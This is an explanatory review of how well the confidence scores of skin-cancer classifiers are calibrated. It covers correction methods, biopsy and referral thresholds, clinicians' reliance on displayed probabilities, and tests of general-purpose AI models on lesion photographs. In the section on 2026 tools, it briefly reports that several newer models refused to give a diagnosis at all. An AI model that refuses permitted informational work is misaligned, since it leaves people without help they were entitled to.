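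The researchers also tested one network, ResNet34, on 830 images from New York. The table covers predictions with confidence above 0.95, which should be right more than 95% of the time.

| Correction | Predictions above 0.95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 666 | 74.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 130 | 83.8% |
| Temperature scaling and augmentation | 119 | 85.7% |

Scaling removed most of the unjustifiably high confidence scores, and augmentation gave a small further improvement. But the predictions that remained above 0.95 were still overconfident by at least 9 percentage points.

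### Changing the training

Label smoothing softens each training label by an amount λ:

smoothed label = (1 − λ) × original label + λ / number of classes

With label smoothing at λ = 0.1 and seven classes, the target probability is 0.914 for the recorded diagnosis and 0.014 for each of the others. The loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.914, so training no longer pushes the logits to grow without limit. Smoothing adds almost no computation to training, but it can easily make the network underconfident. If the network can diagnose a group of typical naevi correctly 99% of the time, smoothing still trains it towards a confidence of about 0.91.

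The amount of label smoothing can also depend on how much experts agree on an image. *SCALE* (2026) describes a study of microscope images of tissue in which softer labels for the images that pathologists disagreed on substantially reduced the ECE. But this method requires several expert opinions per image, which public skin collections lack.

Mixup trains the network on blends of two images and their labels (Gao et al., 2022). A blend of 70% naevus image and 30% melanoma image gets the label 0.7 naevus and 0.3 melanoma, which trains the network to give intermediate probabilities. Mixup adds little computation, but real lesions aren't blends of two photographs, so too much mixing can leave the network with low confidence on ordinary images.

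Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy for each image by a factor that shrinks as the network grows more confident in the correct class:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × log p

where p is the probability of the correct class and γ is a setting, often between 2 and 5. With γ = 2, an image at p = 0.9 counts only a hundredth as much as it would under cross-entropy, so training has little reason to raise its confidence further. The loss is not strictly proper, so true frequencies don't minimise it. If 80 of 100 similar lesions are naevi and 20 are melanomas, the focal loss is lowest when the network gives naevus a probability of about 63%.

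Komisarenko and Kull, in *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness*, point out that cross-entropy encourages good calibration on the training images, but the network then tends to be overconfident on new ones. Focal loss encourages underconfidence, so the two errors may roughly cancel. If the effect of focal loss is too strong, the network ends up underconfident on new images too. Pınar and colleagues combined focal loss with label smoothing, and all six of their HAM10000 networks were underconfident before correction.

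Changing how a network is trained may not be worthwhile if researchers can correct its confidence afterwards. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight image collections, none of them of skin. After correction, no special training loss consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy. Without correction, label smoothing combined with a penalty on overly certain predictions gave the lowest ECE on seven of the eight collections. Carse and colleagues got strong results on skin images by combining focal loss with temperature scaling, so that combination may still be worth testing.

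### Averaging several networks

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained networks. If one network gives melanoma a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.59, the average is 0.79, so the ensemble is highly confident only when its networks agree. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. If each network is already well calibrated, averaging tends to make the ensemble underconfident, which may have happened with the ensemble that Pollastri and colleagues tested.

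Roschewitz and colleagues tested whether to scale before or after averaging, using ensembles of three networks. Scaling each network first gave better calibration on images from new settings, while scaling the average gave better calibration on familiar images in five of the eight collections. Scaling first can also change the diagnosis, as *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* notes. Suppose one network gives naevus 0.95 and melanoma 0.05, and another gives 0.20 and 0.80. Their average favours naevus, at 0.58. Scaling the first network with a temperature of 3 lowers its naevus probability to 0.73, and the average then favours melanoma, at 0.54.

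Dropout at test time is an approximation that takes less computation. Many networks randomly switch off some of their units during training, which makes it harder to memorise the images. Researchers can keep doing this during diagnosis, run the same image through the network many times and average the results. This requires only one trained network, but many runs per image. According to *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, the results depend on choices such as the share of units switched off, and the method tends to give similar uncertainty for all inputs rather than more for unfamiliar ones. A high dropout rate can also lower confidence too far.

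### Evidential learning

Evidential learning tries to get a measure of doubt from a single run. The network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each of K classes, which can't be negative. The probabilities and an uncertainty score u follow from it:

pₖ = (eₖ + 1) / S and u = K / S, where S = Σⱼ (eⱼ + 1)

With two classes and no evidence, each probability is 0.5 and u is 1. With 9 units of evidence for each class, the probabilities are still 0.5, but u is 0.1. The network can therefore distinguish a lesion with strong features of both kinds from an image it knows little about. (These probabilities are the averages of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how uncertain the probabilities themselves are.)

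In *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, Mahin and Li (2026) applied this to 10,010 dermatoscopic images and each patient's age, sex and lesion site. Their network classified lesions by whether they needed a biopsy. They tested it in ten rounds, keeping each patient's images together, and report an accuracy of 92.4% and an ECE of 0.031.

That ECE is weaker evidence of improved calibration than it appears. The abstract gives 0.031 as the reduction in error, while the main text gives it as the final error. The paper reports no ECE for the ordinary softmax version and doesn't mention applying temperature scaling to it. A final ECE of 3.1% would also be higher than the 1.8% to 2.9% that Frenkel and Goldberger got with a single temperature, though their task and test images were different.

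Part of the remaining error appears to be underconfidence. The uncertainty scores averaged about 0.12 for correct answers and 0.65 for wrong ones. With two classes, the method's formulas cap confidence at 1 − u/2, where u is the uncertainty score, so the average confidence was at most about 92.0%, slightly below the accuracy. At least half of the 3.1% ECE must therefore have come from underconfident bins. One possible cause is the training penalty on misleading evidence, which would make a network underconfident if it were too strong. Mahin and Li did not test the method on images from an outside clinic.

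### Recalibrating at a new clinic

All these corrections can fail when the images change. After temperature scaling, Shakir and colleagues' network still had an ECE of 11.6% on smartphone photographs. A correction can also make calibration worse. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, scaling raised the confidence of EVA, one of the recent networks that were underconfident on ImageNet. On the two most severe levels of image damage, EVA's ECE was 0.018 and 0.034 higher with scaling than without it.

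Some methods try to reduce this problem without new diagnoses. Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated pictures of textures to the images used for fitting, about one for every ten. This improved calibration in new settings for single networks, but often worsened it on familiar images, and it didn't help ensembles. *Unsupervised Temperature Scaling* fits the temperature without labels. Using 801 held-out skin images, the method set a temperature of 1.71 for a 152-layer ResNet and reduced the calibration error from 9.2% to 6.8%, a smaller proportional reduction than the labelled fits achieved on HAM10000.

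A clinic can also fit a new temperature on its own labelled images, and a hundred or so may be enough because there is only one number to estimate. When Hekler and colleagues cut their fitting set from 1,000 images to 100, the Brier score after temperature scaling hardly changed, while isotonic regression became clearly worse. Frenkel and Goldberger fitted corrections on only 112 chest X-rays. Temperature scaling improved two of three networks and made the other slightly worse, but vector scaling raised one network's ECE from 6% to 21%.

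By a rough calculation for a two-class network with most confidences between 0.7 and 0.99, fitting the new temperature on 100 images would typically leave a corrected confidence of 0.90 off by about 3.5 percentage points through chance. The error would fall to about 2 points with 400 images and 1 point with 1,000. A few hundred images are therefore a reasonable target, plus a separate set for checking the result.

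A clinic needs more than a few hundred lesions to correct the melanoma probability for local prevalence. If 1% of its lesions are melanomas, 400 consecutive lesions would include about four. An estimate of the melanoma odds based on four cases has a typical error of about 50%, and reducing that to 10% would take about 100 melanomas, or 10,000 lesions. Collecting the 200 melanomas suggested for a precise calibration curve would take 20,000 lesions. The clinic could add melanomas from its older records if it had photographed them with the same equipment, and then use Bayes' rule to correct for the inflated share of melanomas.

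The labels also take time. A pathologist can diagnose most suspicious lesions within weeks, but doctors don't remove every harmless mole. For moles left in place, the clinic could rely on follow-up visits or, if the moles look typical, on agreement between experts, as was done for the HAM10000 dataset. If a clinic used only the lesions it removed, it would fit the temperature to its most suspicious cases, and that temperature might be wrong for the ordinary moles that make up most of its work.

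## Using the confidence in diagnosis: biopsy, referral and clinicians' trust

Even a low probability of melanoma can justify a biopsy, in which a doctor removes some or all of a lesion so that a pathologist can examine it. The lowest probability that justifies one depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to cut out a harmless mole.

### The biopsy threshold

Let p be the probability that a lesion is cancer, C_fp the cost of an unneeded biopsy (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of a missed cancer (a false negative). These costs include scars, worry and lost years of life as well as money. The two choices then have these average costs:

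cost of leaving the lesion = p × C_fn

cost of a biopsy = (1 − p) × C_fp

A biopsy is the better choice when its cost is lower, that is, when (1 − p) × C_fp < p × C_fn. Rearranging gives the rule

biopsy when p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If missing a melanoma is 19 times as harmful as an unneeded biopsy, the threshold for biopsy is a melanoma probability of 1/20, or 5%. At that probability, one lesion in 20 is a melanoma, so the harm of 19 unneeded biopsies equals the harm of missing one melanoma.

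Suppose a network gives each of 1,000 lesions a 2% probability of melanoma, but 8% of them are melanomas. Suppose also that missing a melanoma does as much harm as 19 unneeded biopsies. A doctor who trusts the score biopsies none of the lesions, expecting to miss 20 melanomas, which would do as much harm as 380 unneeded biopsies. The doctor actually misses 80, which does as much harm as 1,520. Biopsying every lesion would have meant 920 unneeded biopsies, so relying on the score did more harm than that, by the equivalent of 600 unneeded biopsies.

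The gap that caused this harm is only 6 percentage points, since the network gave these lesions a 98% probability of not being melanomas and 92% of them were not. A much larger gap can be harmless. If the network gives lesions a 40% probability of melanoma but only 20% of them are melanomas, the doctor should still biopsy them. This is why McKenna and Carse fitted their temperature only to the lower probabilities, where the threshold usually lies.

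The threshold also depends on the cost ratio, which people can reasonably disagree about. In *Robust Selective Classification of Skin Lesions with Asymmetric Costs*, Carse and colleagues (2021) counted a missed cancer as 10 times as bad as a false alarm, which they considered reasonable after talking to dermatologists. They also tried ratios of 1 and 50. The table applies all three ratios, and the ratio of 19, to the same 1,000 lesions.

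| Cost of a missed melanoma, in unneeded biopsies | Threshold | Cost of leaving all 1,000 | Cost of biopsying all 1,000 | Choice based on the 2% score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80 | 920 | Leave | Leave |
| 10 | 9.1% | 800 | 920 | Leave | Leave |
| 19 | 5% | 1,520 | 920 | Leave | Biopsy |
| 50 | 1.96% | 4,000 | 920 | Biopsy | Biopsy |

The wrong score leads to the wrong choice only if the threshold is between 2% and 8%, which corresponds to a cost ratio between 11.5 and 49. Two clinics could therefore use the same overconfident network on the same lesions, and trusting it would harm patients at only one of them.

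The formula leaves out that a doctor can also photograph a mole and look again in three months, and that some cancers are less dangerous to miss than others. With several possible diagnoses, the expected harm of leaving a lesion is the sum of each cancer's probability multiplied by the harm of missing it. Suppose a lesion has a 3% chance of being melanoma, with a harm of 19 units if missed, and a 10% chance of being basal cell carcinoma, with a harm of 4. The expected harm is 0.57 + 0.40 = 0.97 units for leaving it and 0.87 for a biopsy. The biopsy is slightly better, although the melanoma probability alone is below 5%. This calculation requires a correct probability for each cancer, which the network's confidence in its top diagnosis doesn't provide.

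### Whether a good ranking is enough

A clinic could choose a threshold without trusting the percentages. It would sort images with known diagnoses by melanoma score and lower the threshold until, say, 95% of the melanomas were above it. This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so if overconfidence made the scores too extreme without changing their order, the clinic would arrive at a different threshold but flag the same lesions.

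Rajaraman and colleagues found evidence for this argument in chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. When they counted every image with a disease probability of 0.5 or more as diseased, correcting the probabilities significantly improved the classifications. When they instead chose the best threshold for each set of probabilities, the correction made no significant difference. This held no matter how rare they made the disease in the training data.

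The argument is sound as long as the clinic has labelled images to choose the threshold with. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* gives the example of a network that assigns a confidence of 0.9 to half of its answers, of which 80% are right, and 0.7 to the other half, of which only 20% are right. Labelled images would show that a threshold of 0.8 selects the better half. Without them, someone who wanted 80% accuracy might rely on the stated confidences and accept every answer, because the average confidence is 0.8, but only 50% of the answers would be right.

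The threshold must also keep corresponding to the same melanoma risk after the clinic has chosen it. Suppose a threshold of 10% catches 95 out of 100 melanomas at one hospital, and a new camera then halves the melanoma odds that the network gives to every lesion. The order of the scores doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But lesions that used to score between 10% and about 18% now fall below the threshold. If 12 of the 100 melanomas were in that range, the threshold catches only 83. Shakir and colleagues saw a real threshold fail in this way when their network kept far fewer smartphone images than dermatoscopic ones but still misclassified a larger share of those it kept.

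If only the prevalence of melanoma changes, and melanomas and other lesions each look as they did where the threshold was set, the old threshold still catches 95% of melanomas but may no longer be worth using. In the earlier example of a network calibrated on HAM10000 and used where 1% of lesions are melanomas, biopsying lesions with a stated probability of 5% would find one melanoma in roughly 240 biopsies. To biopsy only lesions whose true probability of melanoma is above 5%, the doctor would need a threshold of about 39% on the stated probability.

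Using a single tuned threshold also means treating the harms of a missed melanoma and of a biopsy as the same for every patient. A missed melanoma may take decades of life from a 40-year-old but make little difference to someone dying of another disease, and a biopsy on the eyelid is more serious than one on the back. If the probabilities are calibrated, the doctor can use the formula to set a threshold for each patient without further images. The clinic would need labelled images to find the equivalent thresholds for a score that only ranks lesions, and doing this for every ratio of harms it needed would amount to calibrating the score.

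Ranking is also of little use to a patient who asks how likely a mole is to be cancer. Being told that the mole scored higher than 90% of others doesn't answer the question if the patient doesn't know how many of those others were cancers.

### Referring the uncertain cases

In selective classification, a network answers only when it is confident enough and refers the other cases to a clinician. The share of cases it answers is called its coverage. A clinic hopes that the referred cases will include most of those the network would get wrong, so that the remaining answers are safer.

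Calibration alone doesn't achieve this. ICLR Blogposts gives the example of a classifier that is right on half of its images, and compares three sets of confidences that are all perfectly calibrated. If the classifier assigns a confidence of 0.6 to half of the images and 0.4 to the rest, referring the second group raises its accuracy on the first to 60%. If the confidences are 0.8 and 0.2, the accuracy rises to 80%. If every image gets a confidence of 0.5, there is no basis for choosing which ones to refer. Referral depends on discrimination, which is whether confidence is lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

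Mobiny and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, tested referral on HAM10000. They used dropout at test time, with ten runs per image, and measured uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one diagnosis has all the probability and highest when all seven are equally likely. Unlike confidence, it depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the other diagnoses. All images of the same lesion were kept together in either the training set or the test set.

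The network diagnosed 83.6% of the test images correctly. Referring the 25% of images with the highest entropy raised its accuracy on the rest to 90%, and referring 40% raised it to 95%. (The paper's discussion gives smaller referral shares of 20% and 25%, but its other figures fit the larger ones.) Even with 40% referred, the network still misdiagnosed 3% of all images, which is 18% of its original mistakes.

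The diagnosis of a referred case depends on the clinician. Mobiny and colleagues assumed that clinicians are 60% to 80% accurate, based on earlier studies, and did not test any themselves. If the network refers 35% of cases and is right on 95% of the rest, a dermatologist who is 80% accurate brings the team's accuracy to about 90%. A beginner who is 60% accurate brings it to about 83%, slightly worse than the network alone. These estimates assume that clinicians are as accurate on the referred cases as on the rest. If the images that are hard for the network are also hard for dermatologists, the team would be less accurate.

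Referral worked for most diagnoses in this study, but not for melanoma or dermatofibroma. For these two, there was no statistically significant difference in uncertainty between the images the network got right and those it got wrong. A stricter threshold therefore didn't improve the network's performance on the remaining melanomas.

Referral based on confidence misses the mistakes that the network makes with high confidence. An early melanoma can look so much like a mole that the network gives naevus a very high probability, and every measure based on the network's output will then count the case as safe. In the five-bin example used to explain reliability diagrams, the network made 209 mistakes on 1,000 images. Referring every image with a confidence below 0.9 would send a doctor 400 images, including 155 of the mistakes. The other 54 mistakes would remain among the 600 most confident answers.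 After recalibration, the clinic would know that about one in eleven of these answers was wrong, but not which ones.

A rise in overall accuracy can hide this problem. Kim, Gaibor and colleagues (2024), in *Melanoma Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained 24 kinds of network on 54 combinations of public collections to separate melanoma from everything else. They excluded the predictions with the highest entropy, up to about a fifth of the total, from the final results. Their headline result is that accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.8%. The table shows the network with the highest accuracy after this rejection on each of their four test sets. Sensitivity after rejection is calculated only from the melanomas that the network still classified.

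| Test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle, malignant or benign | 93.2% | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| ISIC 2017 | 89.5% | 96.3% | 87.2% | 94.5% |
| ISIC 2018 | 89.7% | 96.0% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Derm7pt | 83.8% | 89.6% | 65.3% | 65.8% |

The headline result comes from the Kaggle images, where the gain came from fewer false alarms. The share of benign lesions classified correctly rose from 89.2% to 96.1%, while sensitivity didn't change. On ISIC 2018, the network correctly classified 96% of the cases left after rejection but still missed nearly a third of the melanomas among them. With another network, EfficientNet-B1, rejection removed 66.5% of the missed cancers on average across the test sets. Sensitivity on the remaining cases can still be low, because rejection also removes cancers that the network had classified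 correctly.

Someone also has to diagnose the rejected cases. If the threshold of 0.19 reported for the Kaggle result means that the network rejected 19% of the images, it would send 190 of every 1,000 to a doctor. It would have misclassified about 50 of these and classified the other 140 correctly. The test may also have been easier than classifying images from new patients, because Kim and colleagues trained the networks on up to ten collections and don't mention checking them for duplicates of the test images.

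### Referral with unequal costs

Referral by confidence treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. With two classes, a lesion with a 10% chance of being malignant and one with a 90% chance both get a confidence of 0.9, so the network would either classify both itself or refer both. But calling the first lesion benign is risky, and the second needs a biopsy.

Carse and colleagues therefore based referral on expected cost. Their rule calculates the average cost of calling the lesion benign and of calling it malignant, and refers the case if the cheaper of the two still costs more than a referral. Suppose a missed cancer costs 19 units, an unneeded biopsy 1 and a referral 0.5. Calling a lesion benign costs 19p, which is more than 0.5 when p is above 2.6%. Calling it malignant costs 1 − p, which is more than 0.5 when p is below 50%. The rule then gives three ranges:

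| Probability of cancer | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 2.6% | Leave the lesion |
| 2.6% to 50% | Refer to a specialist |
| Above 50% | Biopsy without a referral |

A lesion with a 10% risk goes to the specialist, and one with a 90% risk goes straight to biopsy. But this rule depends on accurate probabilities. The 1,000 lesions with a score of 2% and a true melanoma rate of 8% would all fall in the first range, when they belong in the second.

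To test the rule, Carse and colleagues trained networks on melanomas, basal cell carcinomas and naevi from ISIC 2019, and tested them on 4,972 other images of the same three diagnoses. A further 4,360 test images showed diseases absent from the training data. They started with SelectiveNet, a design with an extra output trained to identify images to reject. They used this output only during training, and afterwards used expected cost to decide which cases to refer.

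This approach reduced the average penalty by about 0.1 units per image, compared with SelectiveNet's own choices, when a missed cancer was penalized 10 or 50 times as heavily as a false alarm and the network answered fewer than about 80% of cases. That is equivalent to avoiding 100 unneeded biopsies for every 1,000 lesions it classified. When both errors were penalized equally, SelectiveNet's own choices were slightly better. Penalties were higher on the unfamiliar diseases.

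Temperature scaling improved calibration but didn't reliably lead to better decisions, even in a test designed around costs. It had almost no effect when the costs were equal, as expected from the ranking argument, because with two classes a single temperature can't change the order of the confidences. With unequal costs, it lowered the average cost when the network referred many cases and raised it when the network referred few. This may be because a temperature fitted to all the images can leave errors near the low probabilities where these decisions are made.

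### How people respond to the figure

In most clinics, the network will advise a doctor, so the effect of its confidence depends on how the doctor uses it. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues studied this with 302 volunteers from 41 countries, more than half of them qualified dermatologists. The volunteers diagnosed dermatoscopic images in the seven HAM10000 classes, first alone and then with help from a network that was correct about 80% of the time.

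Seeing the network's seven probabilities raised the volunteers' accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. The least experienced volunteers gained most. Experts gained nothing on cases where they were already confident. The researchers judged confidence by how quickly the experts had answered. A single probability of malignancy didn't help the volunteers choose among seven diagnoses, though the researchers think it could help with deciding on a biopsy.

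When a volunteer and the network disagreed, the volunteer was more likely to switch if the network gave its own diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave the volunteer's. Overconfidence should therefore make a network more persuasive without making it more accurate. In the earlier softmax example, doubling the logits raised the probability of naevus from 0.74 to 0.95. A doctor who suspected melanoma would feel more pressure to give way at the higher figure, although doubling the logits added no information about the lesion. Tschandl and colleagues did not compare calibrated and overconfident probabilities, so this effect of overconfidence is inferred from how people reacted to large and small differences in probability.

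The researchers also tested the effect of wrong advice on 155 of the volunteers. They took cases that the network had diagnosed correctly and swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis came first. These volunteers' accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 percentage points with normal advice and fell by a median of 6.3 points with the faulty advice. It fell at every level of experience, including among those with more than ten years of practice. Random errors are probably easier to spot than a real network's errors, which tend to involve lesions that look alike, so the experiment may understate how misleading a confident mistake can be.

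Good advice can also spare patients an operation. In a smaller test, 11 dermatologists reconsidered suspicious lesions that they had seen in person, without knowing that the patients had been their own. After seeing the network's probabilities, they switched from removal to monitoring in 7 of 45 decisions about benign lesions, with no increase in such switches for malignant ones. This is encouraging, but so few dermatologists provide only weak evidence about safety.

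Displayed confidence would help doctors if they could use it to tell good advice from bad. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, tested whether people without medical training could do this. Fifty participants judged whether each of 15 lesions was a melanoma or a naevus, then saw a network's answer and gave a final decision. The network classified 12 of the 15 correctly. Some participants saw no confidence, while others saw the raw percentage, a recalibrated percentage, or the recalibrated figure in words, as a number of cases out of 100.

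| Display | Switched to the network's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|
| No confidence | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Raw percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Recalibrated percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) |
| Recalibrated cases out of 100 | 12 of 21 (57%) |

None of the displays reduced over-reliance, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. The table includes only cases in which the participant was right at first and the network disagreed. In one of these, the network classified a melanoma as benign with a raw confidence of 0.94, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer before they saw the advice.

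The display in words had the advantage of being the only one with which participants switched more often when the network was more confident. Cao and colleagues conclude that calibration helps when people see it as a frequency, but their wording complicates this. For a confidence of 72%, participants read that among 100 similar samples the network would predict 72 to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would really be benign. If the confidence is calibrated, 72 of 100 lesions with that score are benign. The display multiplied the confidence by itself, so participants saw a smaller final number as well as a different format, and either could have affected them.

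The test of calibration was also weak. Recalibration lowered the average confidence on the 15 lesions only from 0.88 to 0.80, and the researchers had just 50 images to check whether it had worked. Participants may have ignored the difference between the raw and recalibrated percentages because it was so small.

Across 750 decisions, the network's advice cut the participants' errors from 353 to 249. False alarms fell from 321 to 215, but missed melanomas rose from 32 to 34. If a missed melanoma counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, the weighted total of errors fell from 929 to 861, or by 7%, while the number of errors fell by 29%.

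A doctor's confidence in a diagnosis may not match the network's. *Dermatologist versus artificial intelligence confidence in dermoscopy diagnosis* (2023) compares a network with 29 dermatologists who rated their confidence in each diagnosis. Both made better diagnoses when they were more certain, but the network's uncertainty did not correlate with the dermatologists' confidence (R = −0.06).

If that is right, the two kinds of confidence contain different information, and a doctor who feels unsure could benefit from a network whose high confidence is justified. It would also support Mobiny and colleagues' assumption that dermatologists do as well on referred cases as on others. But the reported p-value of 0.77 suggests that the correlation was based on only about 20 to 30 data points, too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

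### Tools at the end of 2026

People can now ask a general-purpose AI model about a mole, and it will often give a confidence if asked. The model writes this number as part of its answer, so it is not a softmax probability over a fixed list of diagnoses. Researchers can still check it the same way, by comparing it with how often the answers are right.

In *From ABCD to AI*, Andrei, Nodiți-Cuc and colleagues (2026) did this in March 2026 with three models and 100 close-up photographs, half of which showed malignant lesions. Several newer models refused to give a diagnosis. The average confidence in the table is calculated from the paper's separate averages for right and wrong answers.

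| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 80% | 15 points | 82.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 71% | 86% | 15 points | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| Grok 4 | 67% | 80% | 13 points | 83.0% | 75.2% |

Andrei and colleagues single out Gemini 3 as severely overconfident and describe the other two models as better calibrated because their confidence fell when they were wrong. That fall is a sign of discrimination rather than calibration. All three were overconfident by a similar amount, and GPT-5's gap between confidence and accuracy was as large as Gemini 3's. Gemini 3's confidence does seem the least useful for spotting errors, since it averaged 84.6% even on the 26 malignant lesions it called benign. Its Brier score was 0.248, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering "50%" every time on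 this evenly divided set.

Checking one model's diagnosis against the other two would not have solved the problem, because all three classified the same 20 malignant lesions as benign. Those lesions were 40% of the cancers in the test.

In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Lynch (2026) tested stronger models in October. Lynch gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 a close-up and a dermatoscopic image of each of 200 biopsied lesions, with six diagnoses to choose from. Neither model refused, and they diagnosed 84 and 85 lesions correctly, or 42%. Inception v3, an image network designed in 2015 that Lynch had fine-tuned on 68,011 skin images, diagnosed 125 correctly, or 62%. Doctors had found all these lesions worrying enough to biopsy, so all three models would probably do better on everyday moles.

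GPT-6 Astra called one invasive melanoma a basal cell carcinoma with 95% confidence. It gave that diagnosis to 75 lesions, but only 25 of them were basal cell carcinomas. A single case can't establish how well calibrated the model is, but a doctor who had seen these results would have reason to doubt a 95% confidence in that diagnosis.

This mistake might not have harmed the patient much, because a suspected basal cell carcinoma also calls for a biopsy, which would have revealed the melanoma. In a worse error, both general-purpose models misclassified a melanoma on the ear as a harmless seborrhoeic keratosis and produced advice that the patient could be discharged. The fine-tuned network classified that lesion correctly, but it misclassified 17 other melanomas, 14 of them as either a naevus or a seborrhoeic keratosis. Although it was the most accurate of the three, most of its errors on melanoma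 could lead a doctor to leave the lesion in place.

Specialised models have also improved on older image networks. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) reports a comparison of 652 physicians with PanDerm, a large model for skin images, on 1,117 cases that included rare lesions and poor photographs. PanDerm's best version chose the correct diagnostic category out of nine 72.2% of the time. The physicians averaged 65.9%, those with more than ten years' experience averaged 74.2%, and an older network scored 56.7%. The study's stated endpoints were accuracy, balanced accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, none of which would reveal overconfidence.

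Phone apps let people use such tools without a doctor present to question the result. ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026) reports a Northwestern Medicine study, published on December 1, that tested ten apps on photographs from nearly 200 patients. None of the apps met the researchers' benchmarks for both recognising suspicious lesions and ruling out benign ones, and one missed all 20 melanomas confirmed by biopsy. A dermatologist not involved in the study warned that the apps can give false reassurance or cause needless worry. Recalibrating an app that misses every melanoma would at best lower its stated confidence that those lesions are benign.

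Reporting guidelines call for evidence of calibration. The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues lists a calibration plot among the essential items. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting medical prediction models, includes both calibration and discrimination among the aspects of performance to describe. These guidelines cover what researchers should publish and don't set a maximum error for products.

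Regulatory approval does not necessarily mean that the probabilities a device displays are accurate. Sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold can be adequate evidence for a device that only advises "biopsy" or "no biopsy", but both can be excellent while every displayed probability is wrong. A clinic that wants to use the percentage should ask the manufacturer for a melanoma calibration curve, the number of melanomas it is based on, and the kind of patients and cameras the data came from.
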